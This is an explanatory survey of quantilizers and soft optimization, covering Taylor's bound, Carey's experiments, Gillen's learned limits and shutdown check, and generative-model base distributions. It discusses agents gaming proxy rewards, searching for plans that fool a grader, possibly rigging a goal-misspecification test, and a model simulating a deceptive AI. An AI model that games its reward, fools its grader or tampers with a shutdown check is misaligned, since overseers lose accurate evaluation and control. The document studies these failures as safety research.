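# Soft optimization after quantilizers: the LessWrong proposals of 2019 to 2023

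## What is a quantilizer, and when does it beat imitation and maximization?

A quantilizer is a theoretical design for an artificial agent that deliberately stops short of maximizing its score. Methods that do this are called soft optimization (some writers say "mild optimization"), and the quantilizer is the best known of them. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take in the same position, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top slice, whereas an ordinary maximizer looks for the single action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Much of the later argument about it has taken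 place on LessWrong, a web forum with a large AI safety readership, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build, and most of the discussion concerns what such an agent could guarantee and under which assumptions.

The design responds to the fact that designers can rarely write down everything they care about. An action's true utility is how good it is by their standards. The agent works with a proxy utility, an imperfect score that somebody wrote or that a model learned from data. An action's hidden cost is the amount by which its proxy utility overstates its true utility. Taylor's example, in the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, is an agent meant to make money on the stock market, whose utility function doesn't account for accidentally causing a crash. The proxy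 may work well enough for ordinary trades, but the hidden cost lies in the extraordinary trades, where a strong maximizer searches.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for when someone optimizes it hard. Optimizing the proxy often helps at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small artificial example in which true reward starts at about 0.31. Selecting harder on the proxy raises true reward to about 0.68, but it then drops toward 0.10 as the choice narrows to a single high-scoring output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word "overoptimization" only for the decline, where true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. A quantilizer is meant to capture the early gain and stop before the decline.

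Besides the proxy, the agent needs a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution, and a number q between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy utility. The fraction is measured by probability, not by number of actions, so an action that is very unlikely under the base distribution takes up almost none of the top tenth, however high it scores. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over whatever actions the base distribution contains. Choosing the base distribution is itself a hard problem. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

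### Taylor's guarantee

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, c(a) for its hidden cost, and k for the average hidden cost under D. Assume for now that hidden costs are never negative. A quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Hence:

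Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, and so

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a) = k/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The designers only need grounds for thinking that k is small, and don't need to know which actions have hidden costs.

No strategy can match the q-quantilizer's protection and get more expected proxy utility. For any strategy S, let a be the action whose probability S inflates most relative to D, by a factor of t. If hidden costs can be arbitrarily large, all the hidden cost could fall on a, at k/D(a). The expected cost would then be k under D but t·k under S. If S ever takes an action that has zero probability under D, its expected cost has no limit. So to guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, a strategy must give every action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The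 q-quantilizer gets the most expected proxy utility under that cap by giving actions their maximum probability, from highest proxy utility down, until the total reaches 1.

Some natural-looking compromises fail this test, as Ryan Carey, an Oxford researcher, explained in *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post of February 2019. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human behaviour tends to settle on one fixed action. When actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under D, so the possible loss is unlimited. The protection comes from spreading the choice over many actions, and rewarding resemblance to human behaviour does not by itself do that.

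The quantilizer's guarantee covers only one choice, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. If a quantilizer makes two separate choices, each from the top 12.5%, it picks from pairs that the base distribution produces only one time in 64, so a hidden harm that depends on the pair can grow 64-fold in expectation. Choosing once from the top 12.5% of pairs would limit that growth to eightfold. Taylor gives the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute, with both options equally likely under the base distribution. Quantilizing makes no single decision more than twice as likely as before, but if another computer records the decisions as bits and runs the file after a million of them, the trades could spell out a dangerous program.

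### A worked example

Suppose that under the base distribution, proxy utility is uniform between 0 and 1 and the average hidden cost is 0.005. The top fraction q has an average proxy utility of 1 − q/2 and an average hidden cost of at most 0.005/q, so its average true utility is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

| q | Average proxy utility | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
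| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | about −4.0 |

Choosing from the top 1% guarantees no more than plain imitation does, and the guarantee falls without limit as q approaches 0. The best q in this example is √(2k), which is 0.1. If the average hidden cost, k, were 0.02 instead, the best q would be 0.2 and the guarantee would be 0.8. It may not be possible to measure proxy error well enough to set q this way.

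These figures are worst-case lower bounds. If every action carried the same hidden cost of 0.005, a maximizer would get 0.995 and quantilizing would only reduce utility. True utility falls to 0.495 at q = 0.01 only if the entire hidden cost is in the top 1% of actions. Between these extremes, the result depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the average true value of the top-scoring fraction, which is what a quantilizer can expect to get, when both the true goal and the proxy's error vary at random. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, tighter selection keeps increasing true value. As extreme errors become relatively more common, tighter selection first stops helping and then does harm. The case for a quantilizer is therefore strongest when designers fear large, rare errors among the high-scoring actions and don't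 know which actions have them.

### Carey's robust reward problem

Taylor's proof assumes that the proxy never understates an action's worth. Carey drops that assumption and defines a "robust reward problem", in which an agent chooses from a set of actions. The agent knows an explicit reward U (the proxy utility), a distribution D of human demonstrations (the base distribution), and a number k. True utility is U + I, where I is an implicit reward, equal to the hidden cost with its sign reversed. The agent doesn't know which I in a family of possible implicit rewards is the real one, so it looks for the strategy with the best worst case over every I in the family whose average under D is at least −k.

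The condition on k reflects the idea that a teacher may forget to mention some failures when writing the reward, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. In the comments, a reader applied the idea to schoolteachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores, and suggested that a pass mark might remove the temptation for good teachers to teach to the test. The reply recast quantilization as hiring at random from the teachers above some score. That works if the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance". If all the teachers already exploit the test as far as they can, k has no bound and the guarantee provides no protection.

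What the agent should do depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be.

**The unstated part can only hurt.** In this case, which is Taylor's setting, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, equal to the quantilizer's average proxy utility minus k/q. The best q may still be 1, as when the proxy is flat and leaving the base distribution adds risk with no gain. If k is zero, the agent may maximize, provided it stays among actions that D contains. If k is above zero and there is a continuum of actions, full maximization is almost never right. It would require the average proxy utility of the top slice to grow as fast as k/q as q shrinks. Even a vanishingly thin slice would then contribute at least k to the overall average, which is impossible if that average is finite. Carey's follow-up workshop paper, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), allows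 the implicit reward to be positive up to a ceiling b, which lowers the guarantee by a further b(1 − q)/q. In the worked example, a ceiling of 0.01 lowers the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 0.90 to 0.81.

**Losses are bounded, but gains are not.** If no action can have a hidden cost above some limit L, the agent may as well take the top-scoring action, which guarantees the maximum of U minus L. A quantilizer is open to the same loss L on everything it selects, since large hidden gains among the actions it rejects could keep the average under D respectable, and it collects less proxy utility on the way. The only rival is imitation, with its floor of average U minus k. With the numbers above, maximizing guarantees 1 − L, imitation guarantees 0.495, and so maximizing wins whenever L is below 0.505. (The paper's theorem, as printed, says that no strategy can beat the smaller of the two floors. A maximizer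 facing a small L already does; the proof supports the larger.)

**The unstated part can be very good or very bad.** In this case, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. Suppose the implicit reward is a loss of M on every action in a 10% quantilizer's top tenth and a gain of M/9 on every other action. The average under the base distribution is 0.1 × (−M) + 0.9 × (M/9) = 0 for any M, so it puts no limit on the quantilizer's loss, which is M every time it acts. An imitator takes the good and bad actions in their original proportions, so its average is also zero. Any other strategy is vulnerable in the same way, because it must take some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. If the first action carries a loss and the second a compensating gain, the base distribution still averages zero but the strategy loses on average.

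This worst-case construction requires the harms to coincide with high proxy scores. If large hidden effects were unrelated to the ranking, their average would be the same for a quantilizer as for an imitator. But Taylor had already worried about a similar problem. Ordinary human actions may have enormous good and bad downstream effects that roughly cancel, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

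Carey thought the unbounded case was the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because an AI's actions could have arbitrarily far-reaching consequences. The post suggests imitation as a fallback, through projects such as brain emulation or factored cognition (splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for imitators of human reasoning to answer). However, such systems could basically think faster than people but not better.

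For narrower tasks, the post leaves room for quantilizers if four conditions hold. First, it must be enough to outperform a human demonstrator by some small factor 1/q. Second, the human must have put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations. Third, the AI must not make huge, unnoticed benefits rarer than they were under human control. Fourth, the proxy must rise steeply enough among reasonably common actions to justify choosing a quantilizer over imitation. The third condition looks the hardest to check, because nobody has a record of benefits that went unnoticed. Carey concluded that the question was still open and would have to wait for experiments.

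### What the first experiments found

In the workshop paper, Carey tested quantilizers on three standard games, altered so that agents trained on a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, the car should finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for doing so. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play, from 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

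The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three games and did badly on the true reward. In Mountain Car the car parked on the right-hand hill, and in Hopper the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in every game, although the theoretical guarantee covered only Video Pinball, where the implicit reward can only hurt. The results against imitation were much weaker. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey names two gaps between theory and practice that may matter here. The agents had only samples from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated its top slice. With five training runs per setting, the experiments are decent evidence that maximizing a bad proxy is a mistake, but weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

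### When every high score is costly

Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, had raised the more basic objection in 2017 that for some tasks the only way to get a high proxy score is to do something with a high hidden cost. Suppose, in the uniform example, that each action's hidden cost is twice its proxy utility. An imitator then averages −0.5 in true utility, a 10% quantilizer −0.95, and a maximizer −1. Taylor's theorem still holds, since k is now 1 and the bound allows a hidden cost of 10, but it gives no reason to quantilize. Armstrong thought this mainly meant that the designers had chosen a terrible proxy.

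A terrible proxy may not look terrible, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a second proxy that badly overrates an output the base distribution can easily reach. With this proxy, true reward falls from the first bit of selection onward. Even a method limited to modest departures from the base ended with a proxy reward of 0.870 and a true reward of about 0.042. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful theorem, called "Goldilocks' law". It assumes that some of the policies open to an uninformed agent are better than others. Under that assumption, however little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy exists that lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present level of performance. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so the designers may have a different one.

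Armstrong also pointed out that, when the proxy is decent, a q that is too large lets mediocre actions into the top slice, and one that is too small leaves only the harmful actions at the very top. One alternative was to choose among actions that score within a few per cent of the maximum, which keeps out mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. Another was to arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan certainly exists. For example, the designers could ask for one paperclip, cap the reward at one, and leave steel, melting equipment and manipulator arms within the machine's reach. If one safe plan is available, many slight variations on it probably are too, and they should make up much of the top slice. The designers have to be right that the safe plan exists, but for a paperclip they can be fairly sure, because they could work out how to make one themselves.

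## Can the amount of optimization be set from how reliable the goal is?

In the worked example, the best q depended on k, the average hidden cost, and a designer who guesses k too low gets an agent that optimizes too hard. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a January 2023 LessWrong post by Jeremy Gillen, proposes a way to replace the guess with a measurement. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers routinely test a trained model on data it hasn't seen. If they can test a learned goal the same way, they could use the result to decide how far to trust the goal, and therefore how hard the agent may optimize for it.

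### From a test result to a limit

Gillen's agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to act. Every policy a has a true utility V(a) between 0 and 1. The agent has learned a probability distribution over possible utility functions, perhaps from labelled examples of people doing tasks well and badly. For each policy, this distribution gives a curve, φ(v | a), rather than a single proxy score. The curve's height at v is the probability density the agent assigns to a true utility of v. The curve should be narrow for familiar policies and wide for strange ones. Its mean serves as the proxy utility.

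The log loss, −log φ(V(a) | a), measures how badly the curve missed. It is low when the curve is high at the true value, and very high when the agent was confident and wrong. Gillen assumes a generalization bound B, an upper limit on the average log loss for new policies drawn from the base distribution D:

average over D of −log φ(V(a) | a) ≤ B.

The designers could get B by holding back some labelled policies, measuring the loss on them, and adding a margin for sampling error. The bound then holds only with high probability.

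An agent that optimizes draws its policies from some distribution P other than D, and the loss can be worse under P. To bound how much worse, Gillen generalizes q by defining 1/q as the largest factor by which P raises the probability of any policy relative to D. For a quantilizer, this is the same q as before. Taylor's inequality still holds, so the average of any nonnegative cost under P is at most 1/q times its average under D.

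Log loss can be negative, however, because a probability density can exceed 1. Gillen therefore adds a constant C to make it non-negative. The post's formula sets C equal to the lowest possible log loss, which has the wrong sign. If the highest curve peaks at a density of 10, the lowest loss is −2.3, and adding −2.3 makes it more negative still. C has to be +2.3, the logarithm of the highest density, which is how the post describes it elsewhere. With that correction,

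average over P of [−log φ(V(a) | a) + C] ≤ (B + C)/q.

Suppose C is 2.3 and B is −1.5. At q = 0.5 the average log loss is at most −0.7, so the curves are still informative about the policies the agent chooses. At q = 0.35 the limit reaches 0, which is the loss of a model that treats every utility between 0 and 1 as equally likely. At q = 0.1 the limit is 5.7, and the bound rules out very little.

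The last step turns this into a choice. For any P, call G(P) the set of all utility functions that satisfy the inequality. The agent picks the P that maximizes

the minimum, over every V in G(P), of the average of V(a) under P.

A smaller q lets the agent concentrate on higher-scoring policies, but it also lets more utility functions into G(P), including worse ones. The best P balances these two effects, so nobody has to choose q by hand. The bound is usually loose because it allows for the possibility that the model's errors fall on exactly the policies P favours. Gillen thinks this is the right kind of pessimism, because harder selection favours policies whose utility the model overestimates.

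### What makes the target bigger

A full maximizer needs a goal that is accurate for every policy it might find, because one badly overrated policy can ruin the result. Gillen's agent needs a goal that is accurate on average for normal policies and suitably uncertain about the rest. Many more learned goals would meet that standard, so the target is bigger. Gillen argues that the uncertainty is easier to learn than the values, because human values are complex and a rule like "be less certain the further an outcome is from the training data" is simple. The designers could then give the agent one task, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem, without listing every terrible side effect. Gillen wanted such an agent to assist with alignment research.

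Gillen acknowledges that the method needs very high certainty about values before it allows much optimization, and would strongly limit what the agent could do until value learning improves. The scale also poses a problem. If 0 stands for a catastrophe and 1 for a perfect result, nearly all ordinary outcomes may fall in a narrow band near the top, and the curves must be very precise to distinguish them.

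The post demonstrates the calculation on a toy example with 40 policies and made-up curves. As the assumed knowledge of utility improved, the best q fell from 0.63 to 0.36, then 0.1, then 0.02. Gillen also made up the value of B, setting it at more than ten times the actual expected loss. Gillen based this choice on a theoretical bound for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. That bound limits a classifier's error to about 16% when the estimated true error is 1.8%. The example shows that the calculation behaves sensibly, but it gives no evidence that anyone could obtain a useful B for a real agent's goal.

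Two features of B make that harder than it is for digits. First, people can label only the outcomes they can evaluate. Second, log loss has no upper bound, and the simplest margins for sampling error require one. A test set of a thousand policies will probably miss a one-in-a-million failure that could dominate the true average. Mixing a little uniform probability into every curve would cap the loss, but it would also make confident mistakes look less serious.

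*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that relies on a bound on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. A commenter raised a related objection, that Goodhart's law is about failures of generalization, not approximation. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm them, and the reward no longer even roughly reflected what the British wanted. Gillen's method is less exposed to this problem because B covers only the base distribution and q limits how far the agent departs from it. If snake farming was rare before the bounty, a quantilizer would make it at most 1/q times as common. But Gillen agrees that the bound is of little use for situations that never occur under the base distribution.

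### Cutting off the top

If the bound is on the average distance between proxy and true utility, as in Taylor's version, the best P is always a quantilizer. With a bound on log loss, the best P sometimes isn't a quantilizer, and the agent also leaves out the very highest-scoring policies.

The reason is that the two bounds count shortfalls differently. Under a distance bound, a true utility 0.2 below the proxy score uses up the same amount of permitted error for any policy, given the same probability. Under log loss, the amount depends on the width of the policy's curve. For a bell curve, a true value 0.2 below the mean adds 0.5 to the loss if the standard deviation is 0.2, but 8 if it is 0.05. In the worst case, the shortfalls therefore occur where the curves are wide. If the top-scoring policies are also the strangest, they drop out of the selection.

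Charlie Steiner argued in the comments that the best P should still be part of the base distribution, scaled up evenly. Otherwise the agent could improve its score without changing q by moving probability from its worst policy to better ones still below the cap. Gillen agreed and described the method as quantilizing on a pessimistic estimate of each policy's utility, with the complication that the estimate changes when P does.

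In May 2023, Alex Altair's *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution* pointed out that ordinary quantilizers can still pick one of the extreme actions they are meant to avoid. It asked why they don't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead, or just take the action at the 99th. Taylor's guarantee gives no reason to exclude the top 1%. Sampling from only the remaining 9% of the base distribution raises the worst-case hidden cost from 10 times the base average to about 11 times. In the uniform example, it also lowers average proxy utility slightly, from 0.95 to 0.945. Excluding the top 1% makes sense only if the designers have some reason to think that errors are concentrated there.

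Gillen replied to Altair that more knowledge can justify it. If the proxy is true utility plus random error, and the designers know how both are distributed, they can calculate the best percentile and take that action every time, without randomizing. The calculation is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, particularly the distribution of true utility. Gillen was also not entirely happy with the usual justification for planning against the worst case, and hoped people would look for alternatives. Another commenter thought a 99th-percentile action was fine for stacking blocks if most disasters lie around the 99.99th percentile, but would not be enough for curing cancer, which requires something people don't normally do.

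### Plans with many steps

The same commenter pointed out that a policy made up of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not itself a 99th-percentile policy. Taylor's trading program has the same problem, since its individually ordinary choices add up to something the base distribution would almost never produce.

Gillen's solution is to work out the right distribution over whole plans, then draw a plan from it one step at a time, with each step conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose a plan has two steps, each offering A or B with equal probability under the base distribution, and the better half of the plans are AA and BB. The agent picks its first step at random and then repeats it. All the selection happens at the second step, so AA and BB each become twice as likely as under the base distribution, not four times as likely.

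This keeps the guarantee but allows little optimization at each step. If the whole plan must come from the top 1%, and the selection is spread evenly over a hundred independent steps, the agent can discard only the worst 4.5% of options at each step.

It is also hard to do, because to draw the first step correctly, the agent needs to know what share of the possible continuations from each option would end in the top slice. Steiner doubted that the space of policies would often split exactly into steps. Gillen replied that it should be easy to split the base distribution approximately, and hoped to prove that some approximations barely change q, but had not yet done any work on it. The fallback was rejection sampling, in which the agent generates plans from a rough approximation and randomly discards some so that the rest have the right frequencies. This works if the approximation produces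 good plans often enough.

### Objections to the method

One commenter pointed out that almost every way of restraining an optimizer is the best answer to some worst-case problem. For example, a common method in reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base distribution. This method is optimal against an adversary who can alter the reward within certain limits. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* makes a similar point and includes best-of-n sampling, which draws several outputs and keeps the best. A method should therefore be judged by how closely its worst-case problem resembles the real one.

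The choice can make a large difference. For an action with a base probability of one in a million and an error budget of 0.005, the adversary in Taylor's problem can hide a loss of 5,000. With the same budget and a penalty weight of 1, the adversary in the KL version can hide at most about 8.5, because the limit applies to the average of the exponential of the error. A KL penalty is therefore the right restraint only if huge errors are exponentially rare. Gillen agreed with the general point, and thought the post's contribution was to identify the right problem and to replace a guessed limit with a meaningful one. The claim that it identified the right problem is the weaker of the two, since log loss is a convenient measure for training and nobody has shown that it matches how real goals fail.

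Another commenter worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more. Each increase would do little damage, and they would notice a dangerous threshold only after crossing it. Gillen accepted this, but hoped that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to adjust than one set by hand. The advantage is probably small, because B depends on the choice of test set, the safety margin and the assumptions behind them, and a developer under pressure could be optimistic about all three.

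Alex Turner and Garrett Baker had a more basic objection. They argued against building agents that search for plans a "grader" will score highly, because such an agent is in effect looking for ways to fool the grader. An agent meant to make diamonds will find plans that the grader wrongly scores as producing diamonds. They had considered quantilizing as a remedy and asked what the base distribution would be, how to set the threshold, and whether the top slice would yield many real diamonds. Gillen answered that the base distribution would imitate people, or at least contain policies whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that the threshold would come from the uncertainty about utility. Gillen added that a suitable slice would exist if that uncertainty was small enough, but conceded that this would be much harder with a uniform distribution over all possible plans.

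Turner replied that the objection applied only to agents that ultimately want a high evaluation, not to every agent that evaluates its plans. Someone thinking carefully about how to have fun uses their sense of what is fun, but would reject a plan that merely tricked them into expecting fun. Someone whose aim was to find the plan that seemed the most fun would accept it. Gillen had written that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing a grader, but withdrew the passage after Turner pointed to a worked alternative. They still disagreed about the meaning of "grader-optimizer". Gillen took it to mean an agent that optimizes very hard, while Turner took it to mean one that ultimately wants a high score, however hard it tries.

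On Turner's definition, lowering q reduces the damage without changing the agent's goal. But an agent that values diamonds directly may also have learned a slightly wrong idea of a diamond, so limiting how hard it pursues that idea would still be useful.

### When correct beliefs make a limit unnecessary

An agent that knew exactly how unreliable its proxy was could allow for it. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), a team that included Gillen, examined this possibility at the AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects. Their *AISC team report* begins with a proxy that is right on average for every action. Choosing the action with the highest score still leads to disappointment. If ten actions are equally good, and the proxy is equally likely to rate each one a point too high or a point too low, the highest-scoring action is almost certainly overrated.

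The remedy is to rank actions by their expected true utility given the score. For example, if true utilities and errors follow bell curves with mean zero and equal spread, the agent should halve every score. An agent with ideal beliefs avoids Goodhart's law in the sense that, if it maximizes this expected utility, it is not disappointed on average and no form of soft optimization can do better.

As in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, much depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values. In the team's calculations for one family of distributions, expected true utility kept rising with the score unless the errors' tails were both heavier than the values' tails (meaning extremes were more frequent) and at least as heavy as those of an exponential distribution. In that case, the best action had a moderate score. When errors came from several sources, expected true utility rose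 and fell more than once as the score increased, so a single cut-off at the top would not have removed all the bad ranges of scores.

Real agents don't have ideal beliefs, so their estimate of expected true utility is itself a proxy, and maximizing it brings back Goodhart's law. Adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs might be doesn't solve the problem, because the added beliefs can be wrong too. Fischer and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which the proxy tracked true utility closely for "safe" actions and hardly at all for "unsafe" ones. Most of the highest-scoring actions were unsafe, and an agent with estimated beliefs still suffered from them.

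This is the strongest case for Gillen's approach, because a test on new data can reveal overconfidence that the agent cannot detect from its own beliefs. The team was still testing soft optimization when it published the report, so the report gives a reason to limit optimization but no evidence that a quantilizer does better than a maximizer with the same flawed beliefs.

### Two other ways to set a limit

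Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked since 2023 on "aspiration-based" agents. Designers give these agents an acceptable range for the expected total of something, rather than a quantity to maximize. At each step the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each action, then chooses among actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the range. If one action leads to an expected 2 cups of coffee and another to 10, taking the first with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8 gives an expected 5 cups. Many policies usually meet the target, so the agent can choose one with fewer side effects.

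This differs from capping the reward, because an agent with a capped reward may still take extreme actions to become slightly more certain of reaching the cap, while an aspiration-based agent gains nothing by doing so. But the designers set the limit by how much they want, not by how reliable their goal is. If they chose the wrong quantity to pursue, even a modest amount of it may be harmful.

Gillen proposed a different safeguard in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025). The designers describe what they want in more ways than necessary and hold some of the descriptions back. For a coffee-making robot, the goal might be hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The held-back descriptions might be that there are no loud noises, the number of people in the house stays the same, and the robot uses the kettle in the kitchen. If a plan made only for the goal also meets these descriptions,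 it probably isn't exploiting a loophole. If the plan doesn't meet them, something is wrong with the goal. The designers must not keep adjusting the goal until a plan passes, since that would amount to training on the test set.

An agent that knows about the check might plan around it, so Gillen builds the check into the goal: pursue g if g is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. The agent must treat whether g is correctly specified as a fact it can discover but not influence, like a fact about the past. To find out, it simulates a planner that pursues g alone and doesn't know about the check, then tests that planner's plan. The designers give shutdown the higher utility so that an agent that did find a way to rig the test would rig it towards shutting down.

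One commenter thought the check would also block clever solutions, because nobody can describe an unexpected solution in advance. Gillen replied that it wouldn't if the reserved descriptions contained only things the designers really want, but accepted that some of the examples were closer to things the designers merely expect. The kettle example is probably one of these. Another commenter argued that an agent that prefers one outcome to the other has a reason to influence the test. Gillen compared the agent to a patient who hopes for a negative result but doesn't tamper with the medical test, because the patient needs the true result to decide what to do next. The comparison holds only if the agent really has the conditional goal, and Gillen says specifying the key fact inside an advanced AI's model of the world could be very difficult.

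Gillen's LessWrong profile now has a note that most of the writing from before mid-2023 does not represent Gillen's current views on how difficult alignment is. That writing includes the January 2023 post, but the note does not retract the post's mathematics. According to the title of a January 2024 post also listed on the profile, misalignment and catastrophe are the default result of training powerful AI unless there are fundamental advances.

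## Can a generative model supply the base distribution?

A quantilizer is only as trustworthy as its base distribution, and nobody knows how to write down a distribution over safe, sensible actions. The natural alternative is to learn one with a generative model, which produces new examples that resemble its training data. A model trained on human actions or writing could supply as many humanlike options as a quantilizer needs.

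In 2019, a reader commenting on an alignment research newsletter asked whether this idea would survive a very good model, which might predict with near certainty that the person will do X and leave nothing to choose from. A worse model would leave some spread, but mostly because of its own errors rather than anything about people. The person who replied had no great answer, but suggested that people often fail to take a plan because it never occurred to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore vary the starting conditions, such as the order of the options, the temperature of the room or a random word the person has just thought of, and collect the predicted actions. This seemed fine in most cases, although changing the temperature would distort a decision about whether to wear a jacket.

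A language model with a short prompt is less exposed to the problem because the prompt doesn't settle who is writing. Even a perfect predictor would spread its probability over many possible authors. Losing the spread causes trouble in training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that varied the spread of an imitation policy's actions while keeping the average action fixed. As the spread shrank, agents trained to stay close to the policy learned more slowly or not at all.

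### Jermyn's argument

Adam Jermyn worked through the language-model version in a LessWrong post of July 2022, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. For a given task, the base distribution is

P(action | a good human attempts the task).

The designers approximate the base distribution by prompting the model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and letting it continue by describing how to do so. They draw 1/q samples and keep the one with the highest score. The prompt is a weak point because people who wrongly think they are good would write the same words.

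With a single sample, the system just imitates a good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. A user can prompt the model for an extremely capable person instead, but that raises the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the simulated author might be a biologist whose valuable invention also makes pandemics easier to engineer.

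As q shrinks, the winning sample comes from less and less typical authors. The author might be a biologist more capable than any now alive, an ordinary one having the best insight of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and good biologist. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. But the argument doesn't show that power and danger rise at the same rate. In the uniform example, where the average hidden cost was small, moderate selection raised the guaranteed true utility from 0.495 to 0.90.

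Jermyn also objected to the number of samples required. At q = 1/1000, the system draws 1,000 samples to get about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1000). Each further bit doubles the number of samples, so 20 bits would take about a million. Jermyn thought developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer.

Keeping the best of 1,000 samples differs slightly from quantilizing, since the best sample falls in the top 0.1% of the base distribution only about 63% of the time. Taylor's guarantee still holds, because the system can only choose an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing any particular output in 1,000 tries is at most 1,000 times its base probability. This is true for any rule that picks among the samples, even one designed to cause harm. An exact quantilizer could estimate the score that marks the top 0.1% and then draw until a sample scores above it, which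 also takes about 1,000 draws on average.

Taylor's paper describes a technique called "targeted impact" that is supposed to avoid the trade-off between power and safety. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from, because the final condition looked exactly like the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so the algorithm seemed to be the same. Jermyn asked for an explanation in the post, but none of the replies gave one.

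### Is the model itself safe?

One commenter answered that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that aren't built on generative models, not to make generative models themselves safer. The commenter limited this claim to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. They expected the statistical trade-off to matter little compared with the vulnerabilities of an unsafe training distribution. The compute required seemed a more serious problem, but developers might avoid it by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Each answer would then take little compute, though the second model would inherit the 1/q increase in possible hidden harm.

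Another commenter noted that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper bound, and Jermyn doubted that useful bounds exist. Taylor's theorem requires a bound only on the average hidden cost, k, but a catastrophic plan could make k large even if it is too rare to show up in testing.

A third commenter, who had recently published *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, pointed out that some generative models learn from data that includes rewards, such as recordings of people playing the video game Breakout. Designers can then ask the model for behaviour at, say, the 95th percentile of past rewards, which makes it a quantilizer that doesn't need to draw many samples. The commenter accepted that Jermyn's assumption might be more realistic, since text from the internet rarely comes with a score.

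In the "online" version of this method, the model's outputs go back into its training data, so the 95th percentile gradually rises. A developer could keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist, and the results would improve. Jermyn thought gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from simulating humans to simulating a deceptive AI, but he didn't find this very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from a median human to a dangerous model. The guarantee also weakens with each round. If each round fully replaced the base distribution with its top 5%, the guarantee after three rounds would allow up to 8,000 times the original hidden cost.

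In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey (2021) pointed out that a prompted language model is a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. If the base distribution is all human text, a prompt excludes everything that doesn't begin with it and scales up the probability of the rest. For a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, the bound allows a billion times the average hidden harm, even before any selection among the answers. This is a worst case, and most rare prompts are harmless. But designers who trust ordinary human text still need separate grounds for trusting what follows an unusual prompt.

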